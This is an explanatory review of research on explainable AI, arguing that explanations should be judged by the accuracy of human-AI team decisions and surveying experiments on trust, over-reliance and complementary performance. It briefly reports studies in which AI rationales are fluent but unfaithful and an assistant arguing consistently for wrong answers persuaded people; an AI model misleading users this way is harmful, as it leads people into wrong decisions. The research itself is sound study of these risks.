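# Human-AI Team Performance as the Goal of Explainable AI, and How Too Little or Too Much Trust Defeats It

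## What it means to judge explanations by team performance

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of this work serves AI-assisted decision-making, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision and remains accountable for it. For instance, a hospital's AI system may predict which patients are likely to be readmitted, while the doctor decides on their care. People now use general-purpose chatbots in the same way in everyday life. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe people asking them for advice on matters from medical diagnoses to relationship conflicts.

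The AI's *advice* is the answer it recommends. An *explanation* is anything shown with the advice to indicate why the AI gave it. The common forms are highlighted input, similar examples and written rationales. Highlighting marks the parts of the input that counted most towards the answer, such as the harshest words in a product review or regions of an image marked by a heatmap. An example-based explanation shows cases the AI treats as similar and leaves the person to compare them. A written rationale gives reasons for the answer in sentences. Experts can write rationales, and language models now produce them on demand, either as a justification after the answer or as a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models generate before answering. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that neither is necessarily an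 accurate record of the computation behind the answer. A rationale can also be fluent when the answer is wrong.

Many systems also display *confidence*, a stated probability that the answer is right. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should turn out to be right.

### Three goals for an explanation

Researchers have wanted explanations to achieve three things, and a design can achieve one of them without the others.

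One way to judge explanations is by how much people trust the AI. Palod and colleagues write that early XAI methods dealt with narrow systems that were reliable but opaque, so the challenge was getting people to accept them. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with a statement such as "I trust this AI" from one to five.

Researchers also judge explanations by how well they help people understand the AI. They ask people how well they think they understand it, or show them an input with its explanation and ask them to predict the AI's answer. Someone who predicts well has a good mental model of the AI, but predicting an answer is a different task from deciding whether it is right.

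The remaining goal, better decisions, concerns the person and the AI together. *Team performance* is the accuracy, or other measured quality, of the final decisions that a person makes with an AI's help. If it is higher than the person's performance alone, the result is *augmentation*. If it is higher than both the person's and the AI's, the result is *complementary performance*, which some papers call complementarity or synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of errors on the same set of cases:

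L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned the stricter standard into an experimental test. The standard matters in practice because when a team beats the person but not the AI, the AI would have decided more accurately alone. The reason for keeping the person must then be something other than accuracy, such as the law or the need for someone to answer for the decision.

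### More trust, and more missed errors

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured progress towards all three goals on a single task. Participants judged from 24 photographs of plates of food whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time advised most of them. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw its advice alone and 65 saw advice with explanations. Those 65 saw two kinds of explanation, one after the other: four photographs of supposedly similar plates, or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. An attentive person could sometimes use the explanations to catch a mistake, for example when the AI had matched churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce.

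The explanations worked if judged by trust, since the average rating rose from 3.17 to 3.56. Self-rated understanding also rose, from 3.67 to 3.84. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with explanations. The AI therefore augmented human performance by a wide margin, but the team did not reach complementary performance because the AI alone scored 75%.

People trusted the AI more when it explained its advice with ingredient lists than with similar plates (3.68 against 3.44). The two kinds of explanation led to about the same accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, people still answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates but only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so the difference showed only in the cases where the AI erred. A developer choosing by trust ratings would have picked the explanations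 with which people missed more of the AI's mistakes. Measuring understanding would not have helped, because self-rated understanding did not differ between the two kinds, and in a separate experiment 183 people predicted the AI's answers equally well with either (64%). Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists tiring to check and deferred to the AI to avoid the effort.

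More recent experiments with language models found similar results, though with small groups. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles. Accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw its explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence in their own answers. Palod and colleagues asked people, 25 in each group, to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems too hard for them to solve. A written justification raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75% and, by a calculation from the published figures, acceptance of wrong answers from about 53% to 58%.

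Decisions can also improve without a clear change in trust. Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw the AI's written rationale averaged 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its advice. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the rationale, an expert's explanation and a display of probabilities. Each group had 20 people, and none worked unaided. People who saw the rationale therefore outscored the AI, but we can't tell whether they also did better than people working alone.

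### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Such results are less puzzling once we separate how people feel about an AI from what they do with its advice. This distinction comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is behaviour, which for AI advice means following it. In their account, trust guides reliance, but workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system they don't trust, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) includes *reliance without trust* as a category.

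In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways that reliance on automation can go wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See traced misuse to trust that exceeds what the machine can do and disuse to trust that falls short of it. They advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and they already held that with appropriate trust a person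 and a machine could outperform either one alone.

Research on AI advice describes the same failures in terms of reliance. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, especially when the person alone would have been right. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesises that high trust leads to over-reliance and low trust to under-reliance. Papers do not always distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, uses "overtrust" to mean switching to the AI's answer when that answer is wrong.

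### Why a trust questionnaire does not measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They give several reasons not to use a trust questionnaire instead. A trust score records a general impression of a system, whereas reliance varies from case to case. People may rate an AI highly because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice, or they may distrust a system they still have to use. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also lists unreliability, bias and misread questions among the criticisms of self-report scales.

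People's trust scores can be only loosely related to how often they use an AI's verdicts. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between the two, which means trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in use. That figure needs caution because the paper also reports negative correlations within each of its three groups, which are hard to reconcile with a positive one overall. Its comparison of explanations is clearer. People rated written explanations as more helpful than a bare restatement of the verdict, but used the AI's verdicts about equally often with either.

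How often people follow advice is also a poor measure of how well they decide, unless one knows which advice they followed. When Jones and colleagues withheld feedback on whether answers were right, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for the right answer.

### A hundred cases

Suppose, for example, that a person and an AI both answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and their results overlap as follows.

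| Who has the right answer | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Both | 62 |
| Only the person | 13 |
| Only the AI | 18 |
| Neither | 7 |

A person who never follows the AI scores 62 + 13 = 75, and one who always follows it scores 62 + 18 = 80. An ideal chooser, who picks the right answer whenever the person or the AI has it, scores 62 + 13 + 18 = 93. This is the *oracle accuracy*, the highest score possible for any method of choosing between the two answers.

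If the person keeps every answer on which both agree and settles a share p of the 31 disagreements correctly, the team scores 62 + 31p. To beat the AI's 80, p must be above 58%. Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 77.5 on average, which counts as augmentation because it beats the person's 75, but it falls short of the AI.

The same numbers show why greater trust cannot pass the test by itself. Suppose the person follows the AI in a share f of the disagreements, with no ability to tell good advice from bad. The expected score is

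62 + 18f + 13(1 − f) = 75 + 5f

As f rises from 0 to 1, the score rises from 75 to 80, which is the AI's accuracy on its own. If an explanation raised f from 0.5 to 0.9, the team would still be less accurate than the AI alone, even though the explanation would look successful because people would follow the AI more often and accuracy would rise from 77.5 to 79.5. If a weaker AI were right on 13 of the disagreements and the person on 18, the same increase in reliance would lower the score.

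The team can score above 80 only if the person follows right advice more readily than wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures of this. Relative AI reliance is the share of the 18 cases in which the person gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is the share of the 13 cases in which the person keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one. If these are 90% and 50%, the team scores 62 + 16.2 + 6.5 = 84.7. To compute these measures, researchers must know what the person would have answered unaided, so 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had people answer before seeing the advice.

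Studies differ in how they count the seven cases that the person and the AI both get wrong. Under an older convention, staying with the AI's wrong answer in these cases counts as over-reliance, which brings the opportunities for over-reliance to 20. Newer measures include only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is correct, but not both, which leaves 13 opportunities. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach and two using a third, so over-reliance rates from different papers may not be comparable.

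Software can also settle the disagreements through *routing* (sometimes called deferral or hybridisation), which decides case by case whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. Cohen and colleagues tried a simple version on their puzzle data after the fact, taking the AI's answer when its leading option was well ahead of the next and the person's answer otherwise. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the same people deciding for themselves and 60% for the AI.

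The arithmetic above assumes that the final answer is always one of the original two. Ferrario and colleagues note that discussion can also produce a third, as when a person averages two numerical estimates. They also identify several limits of complementary performance as a standard. It is relative, so two poor decision-makers can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It ignores time and effort, so in the example a team that scores 81 passes just as one that scores 92 does, even if the one extra correct answer took hours of checking. And no one can tell whether a team has met the standard until the right answers are known. A person facing one of the 31 disagreements cannot look up whether it belongs to the 13 or the 18.

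## The 2021 experiment that made team performance the test

By 2020, researchers in several fields had reported that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its advice. Bansal and colleagues at the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and the Allen Institute for AI compared the human-AI teams in those studies with the AI working alone. They presented this comparison and a large experiment of their own at CHI 2021, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

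### Earlier studies in which the AI beat the team

The AI alone had done better than the team every time. Six of the eight studies in their table are as follows.

| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews (later study) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income category | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
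| Judging the fat content of meals | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen in surgery | AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Predicting house prices | Average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The meal figures come from the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues described above. The other two studies, on loan defaults and quiz questions, fit the same pattern, although the quiz study gave no exact score for the AI. All the teams achieved augmentation, which made the explanations look useful, but none achieved complementary performance.

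In the first study of hotel reviews, much of the gain may have come from people following a more accurate AI more often. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked groups of 80 people to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI, without revealing its answer, helped only slightly. Showing the answer raised accuracy by about 21% relative to unaided people, and adding a statement that the AI was 87% accurate brought the gain to about 46%. The 74.6% in the table appears to come from the group that saw this statement, since it is 46% higher than the unaided 51.1%. If so, the figure measures the effect of stating the AI's accuracy rather than of explaining its answers.

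Explanations shown with the answer had about the same effect as the sentence. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data and found that highlighted words added 10 percentage points to accuracy, similar examples added 8, and highlights on randomly chosen words added 7. Random highlights contain no information about the AI's reasons, so much of the benefit probably came from people deferring to the AI more often. Lai and Tan also found that people followed the AI more when they were told its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was poor.

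Bansal and colleagues suggested two reasons why none of these teams had beaten the AI. A person who is much less accurate than the AI may have few chances to correct it, especially if the person also errs on most of the cases the AI gets wrong. The way the experiments paid participants, or their failure to display the AI's uncertainty, may also have encouraged people to adopt a simple rule, such as always trusting the AI. The group designed its own experiment to remove both obstacles.

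### Giving the team room to win

The experiment had 1,626 participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 100 in each condition. Each participant did one of three tasks: judging whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, or answering 20 LSAT-style logic questions, each with four answer choices.

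The AIs date from 2020 and were versions of RoBERTa, a language model published in 2019, each trained further on its task. Their scores are therefore little guide to what current models can do, but the experiment only required an AI about as good as the participants. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, and LSAT questions on which it was right 65% of the time. They argued that organisations have most reason to form a team when the two partners are about equally good, and that explanations which fail under these conditions are unlikely to succeed when one partner is much better.

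Participants earned five cents for each correct judgement of a review, plus 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. Someone who always agreed with the AI would score 84% and miss both bonuses. The LSAT task had lower bonus thresholds. Someone who always agreed with the AI there would score 65%, enough for the bonus at 50% but not for the largest one at 85%. On all three tasks, participants found out after each answer whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to rely on the AI.

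One group worked unaided. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some saw nothing more. This confidence-only condition is a more demanding comparison than the bare advice used in many earlier studies, because people can use the AI's confidence to spot some errors. The researchers had also calibrated the confidence of the review AIs.

The other conditions added an explanation:

- An explanation of the top answer highlighted the words that most supported the AI's recommendation. The researchers found these words with LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of an input influenced a model's output.
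- An explanation of the top two answers also highlighted, in a different colour, the words that supported the alternative. For example, a reader of a review that opened with praise and ended in complaint would see both.
- An adaptive explanation switched between these two displays. It covered only the top answer when the AI was confident, and both answers when its confidence fell below a threshold of about 89%.
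- An expert-written version of the adaptive explanation replaced the AI's highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had picked out. It was meant to show how much better explanations of higher quality would work.

The researchers could not find an automated method that produced reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so people wrote all of them. They condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option in the same style. So when the AI chose a wrong option, participants read a competent argument for it written by a person.

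### Complementary performance without a gain from explanations

People who saw the AI's confidence but no explanation judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided people. They outperformed both, which teams in the earlier studies had not done. Every group that received the AI's help reached this complementary performance on every task. Confidence-only help produced a gain over unaided people of 20.1% on the LSAT questions but only 2.2% on book reviews.

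Explanations did not increase these gains. People who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer scored 88% on beer reviews, but neither this score nor any other score with explanations differed significantly from the score with confidence alone. Explaining two answers was no better or worse than explaining one. Highlights written by experts did not help significantly more than the AI's own. The later meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments also found no reliable benefit from explanations.

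Participants nevertheless liked the expert-written adaptive explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% on book reviews, and 63% and 45% on LSAT questions. As in the experiment with photographs of food, the higher ratings did not come with more accurate decisions.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People followed the explained advice more often in both situations, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. Psychologists had already found that explanations make listeners agree with a claim even when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues measured how much this lowers a team's final accuracy.

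Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its answer explained did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that most people could see these mistakes and so learned to discount the AI. In written comments, 30% of the participants who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT questions. This account is tentative, and it fits poorly with a later passage in the paper, which attributes the small gains on book reviews to the AI making much the same mistakes as people. The AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews, so doing 5% better on those adds less than one percentage point to the total.

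The comments also help explain why confidence was so hard to improve on. Some people turned it into a rule, including one who wrote of the AI, named Marvin in the experiment, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." Such a rule would have worked well, because among the half of the reviews on which the AI was most confident, it was right on 24 out of 25. People mentioned using confidence about as often whether or not they also saw an explanation.

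### Why adaptive explanations did not raise accuracy

The idea for adaptive explanations came from the pilot study on beer reviews, where explaining one answer worked better when the AI was right and explaining two did less harm when it was wrong. Since an AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, explaining one answer when its confidence is high and two when it is low might combine the advantages of both.

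As intended, people using the design agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low than those who always saw one answer explained. Their accuracy, however, did not rise significantly. Bansal and colleagues offer two reasons. The AI made some errors with high confidence, and the display did not warn people about them. When the AI's confidence was low, people who doubted it still had to work out the right answer.

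On the reviews, confident errors can account for very little. For both beer and books, only one of the AI's eight errors fell in the high-confidence half. The other seven appeared with both sides explained, just as the designers had hoped. But so did 18 correct recommendations:

| AI's confidence | Explanation shown | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Above the threshold | Top answer only | 24 | 1 |
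| Below the threshold | Top two answers | 18 | 7 |

A review has only two possible labels, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer and rejecting a right one gives the wrong answer. Suppose that seeing both sides makes people reject an extra share w of the wrong recommendations and an extra share r of the right ones. The number of correct answers then changes by

7w − 18r

If the explanation makes people equally sceptical of all 25 recommendations, w equals r and the score falls. The score rises only if w is more than about 2.6 times r, because even below the threshold the AI was right 72% of the time. A general warning to be careful leads people to reject good advice as well as bad. They needed help telling the seven wrong recommendations from the 18 right ones, and two sets of highlighted words apparently did not provide it.

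Participants saw the AI's answer and highlights before forming their own view, which may have made this harder. The researchers acknowledge that people may have anchored on what they saw first.

A later experiment adapted explanations to the person's trust instead of the AI's confidence. In *Adjust for Trust*, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases. They answered alone, then again after seeing a simulated AI's advice, and then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The next recommendation came with reasons to accept it if trust was below 5, and with reasons it might be wrong if trust was above 8. In cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed, accuracy improved by 10–19% when trust was low and by 8–20% when it was high. Showing the same explanations every time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made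 the doctors' decisions worse.

This suggests that the same text can help or harm depending on what the reader already thinks of the AI. But each condition had only 20 or 30 people, and the gains apply to selected moments rather than whole sessions, so they do not establish complementary performance. The method also required people to report their trust after every case, because the researchers could not predict it accurately enough from behaviour alone.

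### Whether final accuracy is the right goal

Bansal and colleagues gave three reasons for judging explanations by the accuracy of final decisions. A rational developer would deploy a team only if it achieved something neither partner could alone. Easier tests, such as asking people to predict the AI's answer, can favour the wrong design, as the experiment with food photographs had shown. And researchers often cited better decisions as a main reason to build explanations, so it was fair to check whether decisions improved.

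Guo and colleagues have since given this position a basis in decision theory. They value an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a specified decision. They prove that an explanation computed from the input and the AI's answer has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the outcome, because it adds no information about the case. It can help real people only because they overlook or misread information they already have, so whether it helps depends on how they behave. Applying their method to the beer and book reviews, they estimated that the various explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

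Explanations have other uses, which is the obvious objection to this test. A person who wants to appeal a refused loan needs to know the reasons for the refusal, whether or not those reasons helped the bank's employee decide. Courts and auditors may need a record of reasons for the same purpose. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. Bansal and colleagues themselves describe a medical model that had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. An overview of the whole model led doctors to suspect that this pattern was spurious. Team accuracy would not have measured this benefit, because nobody was making a decision about a particular patient.

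*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly distinguishes methods for validating and auditing models, which trace the inputs that mattered, from explanations that help people reach and justify a decision. It places LIME among the diagnostic methods. On this view, the poor results for highlighted words show that a tool for inspecting models is a weak decision aid, though it may still be good for inspection. Shymanski and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, also set team performance aside because they want their explanations to help people understand how a system works.

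These uses limit what we can conclude from the 2021 result, but explanations still need to be tested for them. A developer who offers explanations for debugging can measure whether they help people find more faults. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on an audit task, which was to decide whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. Explanations based on the model's internal features raised accuracy by up to four percentage points. A language model stood in for the human auditors, so the result shows that the method can be extended to audits but not whether real auditors would benefit. We also can't assume that explanations are useful in practice, since Chen and Talwalkar (2023) report in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that explanations did not help people detect fraud or match papers to peer reviewers.

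The help that produces the best decision today may not improve a person's skill. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) criticise designers for concentrating on accuracy and neglecting skill, autonomy and enjoyment of work. They trained software on records of 142 people choosing exercises for others. The software selected the kind of help to give in each case, such as an explanation without a recommendation, or advice only on request. They then tested it in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Software trained to maximise accuracy improved decisions and produced complementary performance in both experiments. Software trained to maximise learning taught people more than the accuracy-trained version only in the first experiment, and only among those less inclined to effortful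 thinking. The two goals can therefore call for different help, and an accuracy score does not measure whether people are learning.

### Time, fairness and reliability

Even when the purpose is a better decision, accuracy doesn't measure how long the decision takes. About three in ten of the participants who mentioned using the highlights in the beer and book reviews used them to read faster. An explanation that halved reading time without changing accuracy would be useful, but it would count as a failure in the main analysis. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that in some conditions, showing the AI's advice at the start gave the same accuracy in less time than showing it after the person's own answer. It also found that time pressure changed which form of help was most effective.

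Ferrario and colleagues propose a way to count such costs. They define the gain from complementary performance as the error of the better partner minus the error of the team:

gain = min{L(person), L(AI)} − L(team)

They call the gain efficient if gain ÷ cost > λ, where λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that an institution considers worthwhile. On beer reviews, the AI's error rate was 16% and the confidence-only team's was 11%, or five fewer errors per 100 reviews. People took around 17 seconds per review, so avoiding those five errors takes about 28 minutes, or nearly six minutes per error. Spending that long to avoid an error would be easy to justify in medical diagnosis but unreasonable for beer reviews.

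Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A year earlier, some of the same researchers had proposed in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) that an AI be trained to maximise the expected value of the team's decisions, taking account of human skill and the harm caused by mistakes. They found that the most accurate AI was not always best for this purpose, since a slightly less accurate but more predictable one could be easier to work with. The 2021 experiment used a simpler measure, final accuracy, which treats every mistake as equally bad.

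A team can also achieve complementary performance overall while making more errors about one group of people than another. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, criticise the 2021 experiment for leaving fairness out. They had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Accuracy was about 60% each time, but the average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points without AI to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and the chart.

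The argument is sound, but these figures do not support it. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger differences between smaller samples. Someone who is right 60% of the time and treats both groups alike would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the unequal numbers made no significant difference, yet in every condition the gaps they observed are no larger than chance would produce. A fair comparison would need equal numbers of decisions in each condition.

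Ferrario and colleagues make a more basic criticism. They call complementary performance "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it supports the claim that a process is reliable but does not make the process reliable. In their view, someone affected by a decision, such as a patient, is justified in accepting it if it came from a process that usually gives adequate results. A record of complementary performance is one sign of such a process, as are validation under the conditions of use, training for the people involved, and monitoring after the AI changes.

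Their simplest counterexample is an AI that never makes mistakes. No team can beat it, so complementary performance is impossible, yet a person who always accepts its answers is part of a perfectly reliable process. They also imagine a forensic laboratory in which a certified examiner and a voice-comparison tool nearly always agree. Further consultation with the tool might correct an occasional error, but the examiner would have to document every step for court, and cases would pile up. The laboratory can reasonably welcome complementary performance when it takes little extra work without making it a goal.

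These examples count against making complementary performance a requirement for every use of AI. The 2021 experiment still counts against the claim that explanations improve decisions, because participants had room to improve and explanations did not help them do so. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to mandate complementary performance, since developers could then focus on meeting the threshold and neglect the rest of the process. They recommend that developers report the size of any gain, its stability over time and the resources needed to achieve it. The five-point gain on beer reviews came from crowdworkers who each judged 50 reviews in a single session, with an AI that never changed.

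## What 106 experiments show about teams and their best member

The 2021 experiment covered three tasks and used AIs about as accurate as its participants, so its teams may not have been typical. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for a general pattern with a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. They screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people and AI performed separately and together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, describe 106 experiments. Many of the experiments had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

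The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, for example, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about five points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

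On average, teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The average team would therefore have done better to leave the task to its stronger member. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when unsuccessful studies go unpublished. The researchers found no such pattern in the comparison with the stronger member.

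### Which teams beat their better member

The average hides large differences between kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | Comparisons | Team against the better partner | Team against the person alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| Person better than AI | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| AI better than person | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
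| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | +0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | +0.65 |
| Confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | +0.59 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | +0.66 |

(Where the person is the better partner, both columns make the same comparison. They differ slightly because a separate statistical model produced each one.)

Relative skill made the most difference. On average, teams achieved complementary performance when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Yet the teams that did worse than the AI showed the largest gain over people working alone, at 0.74. Researchers who don't measure the AI alone would therefore find the largest gains in situations where the AI should have done the work by itself.

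The results also depended on the type of task. In a decision task people choose from a set of options or give a number, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams did clearly worse than the better partner alone on decision tasks. They did better on creation tasks, and although that gain was not statistically significant, the difference between the two types was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks are easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea for a picture or the knowledge behind a document while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, both partners worked out a complete answer and the person then made the final choice.

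Relative skill may also explain part of the advantage of creation tasks. Teams on these tasks beat the AI alone by 1.07 but the person alone by only 0.52, which suggests that the AI was usually the weaker partner. The researchers tested each characteristic separately, so they can't say how much each one contributed, and 34 comparisons would be few for working that out anyway.

Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference. The researchers concluded that the field might give both less attention and instead study relative skill, task type and how the work is divided. That advice goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the analysis mostly compares different experiments with one another. An average near zero can also hide gains in some cases and losses in others, as it did for the beer reviews in the 2021 experiment. But the result does rule out the idea that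 adding any kind of explanation reliably makes a team better than its best member.

### Hotel reviews and birds

Teams do better when the person is the stronger partner, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow advice on it. That judgment matters because more than 95% of the systems in the data left the final decision to the person. Their example is an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which an AI with 73% accuracy advised people on several tasks through the same interface. Some participants also read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on particular kinds of cases.

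| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The formula for following the AI in a random share f of disagreements shows how different these two results are. For the hotel reviews the expected score is

55 + 18f

which equals 69 when f is about 0.78. People could have scored 69% by siding with the AI in 78% of disagreements chosen at random, so the result gives no sign that they recognised its mistakes. For the birds, the expected score is

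81 − 8f

which can never exceed 81. To reach 90%, people must have followed right advice much more readily than wrong advice. If they kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed, they settled at least 78% of the disagreements correctly, however much their errors overlapped with the AI's.

The figures fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a simpler one, that advice is easier to judge in the bird task even for people with no special skill. People may be able to check a suggested species by looking at the photograph again, whereas a fake review gives them little to check. The two tasks differ both in people's skill and in how easily they can check the advice, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

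A direct test would keep the task and the advice the same and change only the people's skill. Researchers could train a random half of the participants to recognise the birds, have everyone answer before seeing the AI's advice, and then show both halves the same right and wrong recommendations. If the hypothesis is correct, trained people should more often keep a right answer against wrong advice and give up a wrong answer for right advice. If training improves only their first answers, skill at the task and skill at judging advice are separate. A second experiment could keep the people the same and vary the AI's accuracy. None of the 106 experiments settles the matter, but the data contain one piece of weak evidence that expertise is not enough. Teams with and without expert participants both averaged −0.23 against the better partner, though the experts may have worked on harder tasks with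 stronger AIs.

### What the average leaves out

In the meta-analysis, an estimated 97.7% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in sampling participants. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss of 0.23. Complementary performance was therefore common. Among the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the team beat its better member in 140, or 44%. The average is a poor guide to how any particular team will do, and the characteristics in the table account for only some of the variation.

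Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. In one, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback on it, and the AI then made the assessment. The combination was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their input. In another, the AI estimated whether it or a person was more likely to classify an image correctly and passed on the images better suited to the person. This raised accuracy to 84%, from 67% for people and 75% for the AI. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. The average across the three was +0.22, but with so little data the true figure could easily be negative.

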